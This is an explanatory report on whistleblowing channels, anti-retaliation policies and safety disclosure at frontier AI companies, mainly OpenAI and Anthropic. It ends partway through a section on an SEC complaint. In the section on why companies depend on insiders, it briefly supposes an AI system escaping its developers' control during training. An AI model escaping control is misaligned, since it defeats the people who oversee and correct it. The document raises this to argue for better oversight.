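# Whistleblowing, speak-up culture and outside sharing of safety information in frontier AI companies

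## What speaking up and outside information sharing are meant to catch

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first people able to notice a problem with a new model usually work for the company that built it. They are the engineers who trained it, the researchers who tested it and the colleagues who use it before the public can. Whistleblowing, everyday speaking up and outside information sharing are ways to get what these people know to someone who can act on it.

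Whistleblowing is when someone reports wrongdoing or danger they know of through their work at an organisation, to people inside or outside it. A researcher who writes to the company's compliance team about a skipped safety test is a whistleblower, although in ordinary speech the word suggests a leak to a newspaper. Speak-up culture is the set of everyday working norms under which staff voice concerns early and expect to be heard, not punished. In outside information sharing, the company itself decides to pass safety information to governments, competitors or the public, or to let outsiders in to inspect.

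Retaliation is any harm that someone suffers for raising a concern, from dismissal to quiet exclusion from meetings. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law or the company's own policy forbids the employer to punish the reporter.

### The routes a concern can take

Suppose an engineer notices that a safety test ran on the wrong version of a model. The easiest step is to tell a colleague or the team lead, and in a healthy team someone will probably run the test again. If nothing happens, the engineer can use an internal channel set up for reporting concerns, such as a hotline, a compliance team or a named officer. A formal report leaves a record and should reach somebody whose job is to look into it.

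Outside evaluators, such as METR, are independent organisations that test a company's models or safety practices. The engineer may never contact an evaluator, and may not be free to, but an evaluator can come across the same mistake or ask the question that the engineer could answer honestly. Public authorities, such as regulators and legislators, are also outside the company. Some of them run a whistleblower programme, which *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) defines as a central office that receives and investigates tips and offers informants incentives such as money or protection. The American financial regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, have such programmes.

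The remaining route is to go public through a journalist, a book or an open letter. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), several current and former employees of frontier AI companies joined AI researchers in signing a 2024 letter that argued for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

In Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who covered the Snowden documents for the Guardian says that sources usually raise a concern informally first, generally more than once, and that almost all of them then try an official channel and fail before they approach the media or legislators. This is one reporter's experience, and the sample is skewed because reporters don't meet the people whose managers fixed the problem. Still, it suggests that many public scandals began as internal complaints.

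Each step outward also changes what the listener can do. The team lead understands the test and can rerun it the same day, but may share the team's wish to meet a release date. A regulator may have the power to force a change but little idea of what the test was for. The same article notes that executives worry staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

### Why these companies depend on insiders

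Outsiders can examine a model once a company releases it, but they have almost no information about models that are not yet released or that the company keeps for its own use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the problem this creates for regulators. A law applies only to certain developers and systems, depending on factors such as training computation, capabilities and use. The regulator needs these facts from the company to determine whether a system is covered, but it cannot demand them until it has established that the law applies. New York legislators partly addressed this by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The regulator then has a list of developers, but still does not know what each one is running internally.

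Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that an AI system could escape its developers' control before release, during training, whereas an aircraft's safety risks emerge once it starts flying. Insiders may be the only people who could raise an alarm in time if an AI system escapes control during training.

Organisations that assess these companies also have limited access to information. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence the institute had gathered from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it could not assess how much the companies spend on protecting model weights (the files of learned numbers that make up a model), because companies rarely disclose this. It also found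 it hard to tell a company with bad practices from one that merely publishes little, a distinction that employees can often make easily.

Trade secrecy widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing has been particularly effective where insiders know things outsiders cannot, as with corporate wrongdoing, and that intellectual property protections create the same situation in AI.

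Unlike accounting fraud, many of the dangers of AI break no law. A team may discover that its model is unexpectedly good at persuading people, and its managers may decide to carry on, without anyone having done anything illegal. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that rules protecting someone who reports a likely breach of existing law might not easily cover someone who reports a catastrophic risk. Public health rules might cover some such cases, but Haykel thought it less clear that they would cover AI persuasion or other exotic risks. An employee may be the only person who knows of such a risk, yet have no rule to cite and no certainty of protection.

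### Risks that nobody has listed

An unmanaged risk is a danger that no control addresses because nobody listed it, noticed it or acted on it. Frontier AI companies list some dangers in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will find and limit severe risks from its models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The frameworks usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Staff then build tests and safeguards for the listed dangers.

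Campos and colleagues give an example of how a company can miss a danger despite having such a list. In it, a company estimates how much its model could help someone make a biological weapon, assuming that the help comes from what the model learned in training. Its engineers then increase the amount of text the model can take in at once. Users can now give the model the relevant papers, so it may be dangerous because of knowledge it did not learn in training. The estimate is then wrong, even though biological weapons were on the list.

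Their main remedy is open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without limiting themselves to predefined risk categories. They want both company staff and outsiders to do it, and they want companies to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. But they also expect that people will discover some dangers by accident while looking for something else, which is why they want a speak-up culture at AI companies in particular.

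Campos and colleagues deliberately base their framework on older industries, above all aviation and nuclear power, and borrow some practices from finance, such as board risk committees and independent auditors. People in aviation use the term "just culture" for a culture without retaliation for reporting problems. The framework's definition of risk culture comes from the European Central Bank. For outside information sharing, Campos and colleagues start from the rule that American listed companies must disclose the risks they face to investors, and would extend it to the risks that an AI company's products pose to society. They would also have companies report incidents to regulators or to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

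The evidence from other industries on whether their reporting practices would work in AI is mixed in quality. One objection is that aviation learned much of what it knows from accidents, so its staff can compare a concern with known failures, while AI employees have a much shorter record to draw on. But if some AI accidents would be too large to learn from, early reports matter more in AI than in aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the use of established risk management in frontier AI as comparatively limited.

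SaferAI, the non-profit where most of the framework's creators work, turned it into a scoring system. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A score of 0% means the company's framework does not address the criterion, 10% that the company barely acknowledges it, and 100% that the text meets the highest standard. One researcher scored three of the groups, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

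No company scored above 10% on identifying unknown risks. To score well, a company has to commit to a process, before release, for finding dangers that nobody has listed, and to explain why the people doing it have enough expertise, time and access to the model. According to the discussion of results, eight of the twelve companies scored 0% and the rest 10%, though the detailed score table lists nine at 0% and three between 7% and 10%. Ideas for such a process already exist, such as the workstream in OpenAI's earlier, beta framework for adding new categories of risk as they emerged.

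A score of zero here reflects only what a company's published policy contains. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in research from 2022 but got no credit for it, because the practice does not appear in version 2.2 of its policy, which SaferAI scored and Anthropic has since replaced. Some companies may well search for unknown risks without having promised to. But an employee who finds a danger the policy does not list cannot count on the published procedures for a next step, and has to raise the concern without a planned process.

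SaferAI's criterion on speak-up culture only partly fills this gap. It requires clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees speak up "on matters of non-compliance". If everyone has followed the framework, someone who finds a danger it omits has no non-compliance to report. Multiplying out SaferAI's weights also shows that speak-up culture makes up only about 0.8% of a company's overall score, and sharing information with governments and industry peers about 0.4%, so a company could overhaul both with little effect on its ranking.

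### From seeing a hazard to dealing with it

An unlisted hazard remains unless someone notices it, recognises it as a hazard and speaks up, and someone with authority then hears the concern and acts on it.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses pile up. Say ten people see a flaw, and each of them, independently, has a probability of 0.1 of speaking. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 35%, so the chance that at least one speaks is

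1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The 65% chance that at least one of the ten speaks up falls to about 33% if there is also a 50% chance that something frightens all ten into silence. If management then acts on half of what it hears, the chance that the company acts is about 16%. In roughly five cases out of six, ten people knew about the flaw and the company did nothing.

The result depends heavily on the first step's assumption that witnesses decide independently. The shared fear lowers each person's overall chance of speaking from 10% to 5%. If the ten had instead each become half as willing to speak for private reasons, at least one would still speak 40% of the time, compared with 33% when the fear silences either all of them or none. With fifty witnesses, the figures are 92% and 50%. A large staff therefore protects a company much better against individual shyness than against a shared fear, which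 might come from one visible dismissal or from a contract that everyone has signed. Researchers call this kind of silence a chilling effect, in which people who were not punished themselves keep quiet because they saw or feared that others were.

Changing one assumption at a time gives a feel for which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Chance that the company acts on the flaw |
|---|---|
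| None | 16% |
| Only three people see the flaw | 7% |
| Twenty people see it | 22% |
| Each person is twice as likely to speak | 22% |
| The chance of shared fear falls from 50% to 25% | 24% |
| Management acts on three quarters of what it hears | 24% |

The row with three witnesses is uncomfortable for AI companies because they have good security reasons to limit who sees an unreleased model. Adding witnesses, however brave, cannot raise the result above 25% while the shared fear remains and management often fails to listen.

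It may not be too harsh to suppose that management acts on only half of warnings. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have an incentive to pass good news upward, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of what it needs to know about risk. If a warning has to pass through three managers, and each forwards four warnings in five, it reaches senior management about half the time, and senior management must still decide whether to act on it.

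The model doesn't account for the chance that one person speaking up may embolden the next, or that managers who must investigate every false alarm may start to ignore the real ones. Recognising a hazard is also harder than "ten people see a flaw" suggests. To report one to a regulator, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, an insider must also understand why the matter is significant under the rules, and then accept a risk to their career even where the law offers protection. Measured values for these probabilities would help, but *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* reports that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist in any field.

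The same arithmetic supports letting outsiders in. Suppose an outside evaluator has a 30% chance of finding the flaw without help, and the company fixes half of what the evaluator reports. If the internal and outside routes fail independently, the chance that the company deals with the flaw rises from 16% to about 29%, higher than in any row of the table. But their failures are probably linked. If the managers who ignore their staff also ignore the evaluator, the chance is about 26%, and it could not exceed 50% even if the evaluator found every flaw. Getting past that limit requires reporting to someone who can act without management's consent, such as a regulator with the power to stop a release.

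## Designing the internal channel and handling a report

Official figures fit the Snowden reporter's experience. *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, in which three quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised the matter inside their organisation. How a company handles an internal report depends partly on how it has designed its internal channel.

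By mid-2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy that deals with AI safety. OpenAI's policy grew from three pages in October 2024 to thirteen in the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January. Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025 and updated it in February 2026.

Two outside standards help in judging internal channels. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires employers with 50 or more workers to run one. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, assign an impartial person or department to follow up, and give the reporter feedback within three months. ISO 37002, the International Organization for Standardization's voluntary 2021 guideline, divides the work into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding a report. Neither standard is specific to AI.

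### What staff may report

OpenAI sorts concerns into "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, such as through fraud, harassment or mishandling confidential data. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red teaming, weak safeguards against known misuse and emerging risks from new model capabilities. An employee who finds a danger that the Preparedness Framework omits can therefore report it without naming a broken rule.

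Some cases count as either an AI Safety Concern or Misconduct depending on intent. OpenAI lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as an AI Safety Concern, but treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as Misconduct. Someone who finds that a team skipped a test usually can't tell whether the team did it on purpose. Yet OpenAI investigates Misconduct under deadlines and only reviews AI Safety Concerns, with no deadlines.

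Anthropic's policy is much narrower. It covers suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is why AIWI calls it partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Other misconduct falls under company policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists two further routes for safety matters, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff share concerns and suggest improvements. A researcher worried about a danger that the RSP leaves out can post in the forum, but the anonymous channel is for RSP violations.

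One argument for a narrow scope is that whoever receives a report knows which standard to apply, and the reporter can point to the sentence that applies. OpenAI's definition is wide enough to include a model's misleading answers if they could cause harm, so a Compliance team could spend much of its time on product complaints.

If the scope of a reporting channel is tied to a company document, the company can change the scope by rewriting the document. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) is version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for walking back a commitment to pause. Once a company deletes a commitment, staff can no longer report a breach of it as noncompliance, even if they thought it essential. One extra line in the reporting policy would fix this by allowing staff to raise any good-faith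 concern about severe harm, whether or not the RSP mentions the danger.

### Who may report and who receives the report

OpenAI opens its channel to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contract staff must go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The policy's general definition of who is covered leaves out former employees, but an appendix for the EU adds them, along with job applicants, shareholders and others whom the Directive protects. An engineer who resigns in California over a safety dispute is therefore in a weaker position under the policy than one who resigns in Dublin.

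Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and board members. AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models, but wanted Anthropic to clarify this. Whether the policy covers outside evaluators matters because they may be the first to see that a test went wrong.

Choosing who receives reports is harder. OpenAI's 2024 channel ran through its legal team, and Transformer noted that the same team would have to respond on the company's behalf in any dispute. In the 2026 version, Compliance manages the reporting line, tracks each concern and brings in experts. AIWI welcomed the change in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) but found it still unclear how independent Compliance is of the legal team, human resources and executives.

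At Anthropic a report goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the RSP. Jared Kaplan held that position in December 2025. The officer knows the policy well and is well placed to get a faulty test repeated quickly. But a report of noncompliance implies that the officer's own programme has failed, even if the officer did nothing wrong, and this creates a temptation to interpret the RSP as allowing what happened.

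Anthropic lets the reporter name another senior leader to receive the report. In the December 2025 version, according to AIWI, a report about the officer's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Being able to choose another recipient helps only if the reporter already suspects that the officer is involved, and that recipient is another executive, who may care about the same release date. The board receives an update every quarter. It would be safer to send every formal report to two people at once, one of them a board member with no part in running the RSP, because nobody would have to guess about conflicts beforehand.

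OpenAI confirms that no conflict of interest exists before it assigns a Misconduct report. It makes no such promise for AI Safety Concerns, where the people best able to judge a technical complaint are often those who did the work in question.

### Anonymity

OpenAI's Integrity Line takes written and spoken reports. OpenAI promises that it cannot use metadata to identify someone who reports anonymously. Compliance can ask the reporter questions through the line, and the reporter can answer without giving a name. Anthropic uses NAVEX, a commercial provider of reporting lines, for anonymous reports.

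Being able to ask follow-up questions is very useful in technical cases. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and an engineer who withholds too much detail may write something like "the bio tests were done badly". Asking which test, and on which date, can make such a report specific enough to investigate.

The details in a report can identify the reporter even when the name is hidden. If only four people saw the log of a test run, a precise complaint about that log narrows the possible sources to those four, and the experts whom Compliance consults may well work with them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff can consult internal experts under confidentiality safeguards, with procedures that shield the details where necessary. An investigator could also ask for the version numbers behind every test in the release,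 not just the suspicious one, which would hide the source better and might turn up other mistakes.

Staff also need to be able to learn about the channel without revealing their interest in it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders of frontier AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote of the reporting procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. These two accounts are anecdotes, but a company can address both problems by training everybody, so that attendance does not single anyone out, and by putting the rules where people can read them unobserved.

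### What happens next, and by when

OpenAI says that it aims to acknowledge a report of Misconduct within two business days and that it then assigns the report to an investigation team, usually in Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved, decides whether anyone broke the law or a policy, and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. Depending on how serious the allegation is, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. Both time limits are shorter than those in the EU Directive.

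None of those deadlines applies to AI Safety Concerns. OpenAI prefers staff to settle these in ordinary research and launch discussions because, it says, judging them takes a lot of context. If that fails, the employee can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Compliance then works with experts to review whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If not, Compliance can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature".

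Compliance checks how the company reached a decision, not whether the model is safe. This makes some sense, because a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule biologists on a biology test, and colleagues would soon stop arguing openly if every technical disagreement set off an investigation. But a reckless decision by well-informed people passes the review. The policy also encourages staff to consider whether a decision had good intent, sound reasoning and real debate behind it, and says that if so, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. That is reasonable advice for most disputes, but it is of little use to an employee who is alone in correctly believing that a model is dangerous.

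At Anthropic, by contrast, only a formal report starts the process. Employees can also approach the company informally, which lets them ask a question without accusing anyone. But an employee may believe they have reported a problem when the listener believes they have only had a chat, and there may be no record of the conversation.

Much the same can happen at OpenAI, because the ordinary discussions it prefers don't have to leave a record. But OpenAI expects its managers to escalate issues promptly, and Compliance tracks whatever reaches it. To keep informal talks without losing what people say in them, a company could require the listener to ask at the end, "Do you want this to be a report?" and to write down the date and the answer.

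Neither policy gives the reporter a right of appeal. OpenAI warns that not every safety concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction, and AIWI noted that someone who disagrees with the outcome has no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee. An appeal could be as simple as a right to have one board member read the original report along with the company's answer.

The table sets the three procedures side by side.

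| | OpenAI: Misconduct | OpenAI: AI Safety Concerns | Anthropic: RSP noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| First receiver | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, Integrity Line and others | Working discussions, then Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Conflict of interest | Company checks before assigning | No stated check | Reporter can name another senior leader |
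| Acknowledgement | Aim of 2 business days | No deadline | No deadline |
| Update to reporter | Within 30 days, with exceptions | When the review ends | No deadline |
| Board | Audit Committee, if serious enough | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates | Quarterly update |
| Appeal | None | None | None |

### One report under both policies

In a hypothetical case, an engineer sees in a log that a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons ran on a version weakened by extra training to refuse such questions. That version refused often and scored low, and the company now considers the model safe enough to release. The company's safety framework promises a test but does not specify which version to use, so nobody has broken a law. The engineer sees the log on a Monday, day 1, and the release is three weeks later, on day 22.

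At either company the engineer probably starts by telling the colleague who ran the test. On day 4 the colleague replies that the difference is small and there's no time to repeat the work. On day 5, a Friday, the engineer decides to take it further.

At OpenAI, the engineer writes anonymously to the Integrity Line. If Compliance treats the report as Misconduct because the colleague may have chosen the weakened model deliberately, it aims to acknowledge the report by Tuesday, day 9. An investigator then gathers the logs and interviews the people who ran the test. The engineer should get an update by day 35, thirteen days after the release.

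If Compliance treats the report as an AI Safety Concern, which seems more likely when nobody can show intent, there is no deadline. Compliance finds an expert in biological testing and asks whether the people who approved the release had enough information. The outcome depends on how the expert interprets that question. If the approvers never knew about the weakened version, they lacked information, and Compliance has good reason to go to the Safety Advisory Group. But if one of them had seen a footnote about it, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made the decision and tell the engineer that the review was over.

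At Anthropic the engineer might first mention the log to someone who works on the RSP. If that counts as informal outreach, it triggers no further steps. On day 5 the engineer makes a formal report, through NAVEX or in person, and has to show which part of the RSP the test failed to meet. Version 3.4 has sections on what the company's Risk Reports should contain and how it prepares them, so the engineer would most likely argue that a Risk Report based on this test would mislead its readers. If the officer decides that the RSP leaves the choice of model version to the testers, the channel does not cover the matter, however dangerous the model is.

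The engineer also has to decide whether the Responsible Scaling Officer should judge the report. An officer who has already relied on the result has a reason to defend it. The engineer can name someone else, but a junior engineer may not know who has relied on the result. No one has a deadline to answer. If the board gets updates every 91 days, there is about a 19% chance that one falls in the 17 days between report and release, so the model would probably be released before the directors' next scheduled update.

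Repeating the test might take two days, so both timetables look odd. They run forward from the day of the report, which makes sense for harassment or fraud, where the harm has usually begun and the company needs time to be fair to the accused. A dangerous-capability test informs a decision on a known date, so the deadline for answering a report about it should be counted back from that date. A workable rule would prohibit releasing a model, or putting it into wide internal use, while a report about its safety tests awaits a written answer. Staff could abuse such a rule to stall a launch they dislike, but a limit of, say, five working days for the answer would contain most of that damage.

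California law might give this engineer a little more. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel that a select group of employees can use to report catastrophic risks. They must also send monthly updates to the person who reported, but these would again come after the release.

### What the other companies have published

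Google's public code of conduct lists who staff can take concerns to, forbids retaliation, and applies to contract staff as well as employees. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies in late 2025, Google DeepMind answered that it had a public whistleblowing policy, pointed to the code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. Outsiders can't read the internal policies, so they can't tell who receives a report about a dangerous model or how quickly the recipient must act.

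Meta's public code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the public cannot access. In 2026, Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing further AI protocols, which would let staff report, anonymously if they wish, noncompliance with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. All such reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Because a Chief AI Officer is responsible for the company's AI work, Meta seems to be creating the same conflict of interest that Anthropic's default receiver already has.

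xAI has published no policy, though it has stated that employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. Its answers to the 2025 survey describe a thin internal channel. Of the five kinds of concern on the form, it ticked only violations of laws and regulations, leaving out breaches of its own safety framework. Staff could report anonymously, but the policy specified no technical measures to protect their identity, and there were no deadlines.

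The French company Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel where "users" can report potential issues or fraud, so it is unclear whether the channel is for staff. The Future of Life Institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on the subject. Alibaba Group has an old code of ethics that sends reports of legal or code violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation, but it doesn't address AI specifically.

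AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and academics. It grades companies only on openness, at three levels: admitting that a policy exists, publishing the policy, and publishing what happens to the reports. The case for publishing the policy is strong. AIWI argues that a policy contains procedures and legal guarantees, so publishing it gives competitors nothing, and that staff who are afraid to ask about the rules can read them at home. AIWI concedes that a published policy can still be bad.

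AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish.

It is hard to say how much the campaign has achieved. OpenAI had published its policy before the campaign began, after a scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That is a little generous, since California's governor had signed SB 53, which requires an internal channel, less than three months earlier. Because OpenAI's old policy was public, AIWI was able to send the company 13 recommendations on it. By AIWI's count, the new version addresses eight of them at least partly, including three of the five it called critical, though OpenAI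 told AIWI that the revision was under way before the feedback arrived.

### The scores against the texts

The Future of Life Institute quantified the comparison in its Summer 2026 index. It drew up 29 items, based on ISO 37002, the EU Directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some specific to AI. It scored each company from 0 to 10 on each item, giving 0 where it had no information. The items fall into five groups, and the published totals for the leading companies fit a simple average of the five group averages.

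| Group | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Running and checking the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

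The large gap between the first four companies and the rest is believable, but the order at the top is not. OpenAI gets 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although its policy plainly describes this feature and AIWI had already counted it among the strengths of the 2024 version. Full marks for this feature would raise OpenAI's total to 5.6.

A larger error goes the other way and raises OpenAI's score. OpenAI gets 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 10 for giving feedback within three months, but its deadlines apply only to Misconduct. For safety concerns, the kind of report the index is meant to encourage, both scores should arguably be 0, which would lower the total by 0.8. The institute also gives OpenAI 0 for protecting reports to AI safety bodies and regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI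 full marks on the same item under its older, shorter policy. The new policy protects reports to any authorised agency and names the California Attorney General's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. Restoring the 10 would add 0.5 to the total.

With all three corrections, OpenAI's total is 5.3, almost the same as before. But each correction alone changes the total by at least roughly the gap between first and third place.

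Google's four scores for AI safety provisions are all 10, but their average is listed as 9. With an average of 10, Google's total would be 5.8, the highest in the table. The totals for xAI and Mistral also do not match their item scores, which would give 1.2 and 0.1.

The kind of evidence behind the scores matters more than how they add up. The institute scored OpenAI and Anthropic mainly on published texts that anyone can check. For Google it relied on the company's own survey answers, and for Meta on survey answers and a public harassment policy. Meta's group score for AI safety provisions rose from 0 in November 2025 to 8 in 2026, although Meta described the relevant protocols as still under development. A company can thus score well by answering survey questions about documents that nobody outside has read, while a company that publishes its policy opens it to criticism. When two scores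 are as close as 5.6 and 5.4, the one backed by a published policy deserves more trust.

SaferAI's ratings avoid that problem because they use only published safety frameworks, but they also provide less information about the channel itself. Speak-up culture is one of their governance criteria, the group with the widest gap between typical and best practice. Stelling and colleagues found a median governance score of 20%, while a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would reach 75%. Most companies could therefore improve by adopting commitments their rivals have already made. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, which in a bank would check whether the people who receive reports act on them.

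In the Future of Life Institute's table, companies also score lowest on checking their systems. All nine score 0 for measuring how well their channel works and 0 for having an outsider certify it, and only Meta earns any points in that group, for training its staff. Anthropic may deserve slightly more than 0. AIWI noted that Anthropic's policy commits it to verify compliance through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews, and called this a first among frontier AI companies. The commitment gives no details about what Anthropic measures or who does the reviews, so a low score is fair, but companies that have promised nothing also get a 0.

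## Protecting reporters from gag clauses and retaliation

Meta scored fairly well for protection from retaliation, but the Future of Life Institute told the company to strengthen its protections because it was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company. An employee deciding whether to report something will probably pay more attention to how the company treats its critics than to the wording of its policy.

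### What a company can use against a reporter

Most of these tools have an ordinary use. Confidentiality terms, for example, stop staff from giving model weights to a competitor, but a company can write them so broadly that they also cover an account of a skipped safety test. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even true statements that reveal nothing confidential.

Equity gives the company another source of leverage. Many AI company employees receive part of their pay as equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over several years. While the company is private, they usually need its cooperation to sell, so people with valuable shares can still depend on the company to turn them into money after they leave.

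Dismissal is the most visible harm, but some staff expect subtler retaliation. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey thought that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than termination. William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, alleges similar treatment in a November 2025 lawsuit. According to the Future of Life Institute's record of such cases, Huesman says he reported a supervisor's misconduct, the supervisor then "undermined, marginalized and ultimately blacklisted" him, and he resigned as a result. No court had ruled on his claims when the institute recorded the case.

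In AI research, quiet retaliation could involve computing power, since a researcher can do very little without it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, complained when he resigned in 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. He did not call this retaliation. Companies ration computing power all the time, so outsiders would struggle to spot a cut meant to punish one researcher.

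### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

Companies often offer departing employees extra pay in return for silence, and those who refuse give up only the extra pay. Under OpenAI's agreement, people risked losing pay they had already earned, which a California employment lawyer told Vox was "egregious and unusual".

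The secrecy term helps explain why the arrangement stayed hidden, since nobody who had signed could safely warn the next person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up equity to keep the right to criticise the company. Piper's article was published in May.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. A second Vox report, a few days later, made it harder to accept that he had not known. Termination letters had given people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, and the provision dated from 2019. Vox also published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the holding company for OpenAI's equity wide power over people's stakes.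 His signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but it does mean that he was given documents containing the provision.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees, and told current ones, that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed the departure agreement. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", a spokesperson told CNBC. The company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (quoted in Quartz), meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

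The clause could silence former staff without being enforced, which weakens OpenAI's defence that it never enforced it. Suppose a leaver holds $2 million in vested units and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will carry out its threat. Giving one critical interview then has an expected cost of $100,000 and no financial benefit, so most people would keep quiet. Everyone who left also received the same paperwork and so had the same reason to be afraid, which a large staff does little to offset.

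Commenters on the forum thread *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* pointed out that, even after the May letter, OpenAI still controlled who could sell vested units. A promise not to cancel someone's stake is worth less if the company can keep that person out of every sale. One commenter also disliked Altman's offer to fix old agreements for anyone who contacted him, because people who feared the company would have to identify themselves to its chief executive.

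### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's retreat dealt with public criticism of the company but did not settle whether its contracts had also discouraged people from going to the government. Anonymous whistleblowers took that question to the SEC. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, summarised the complaint in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), after the Washington Post obtained the firm's letter to the agency from a source in Congress.

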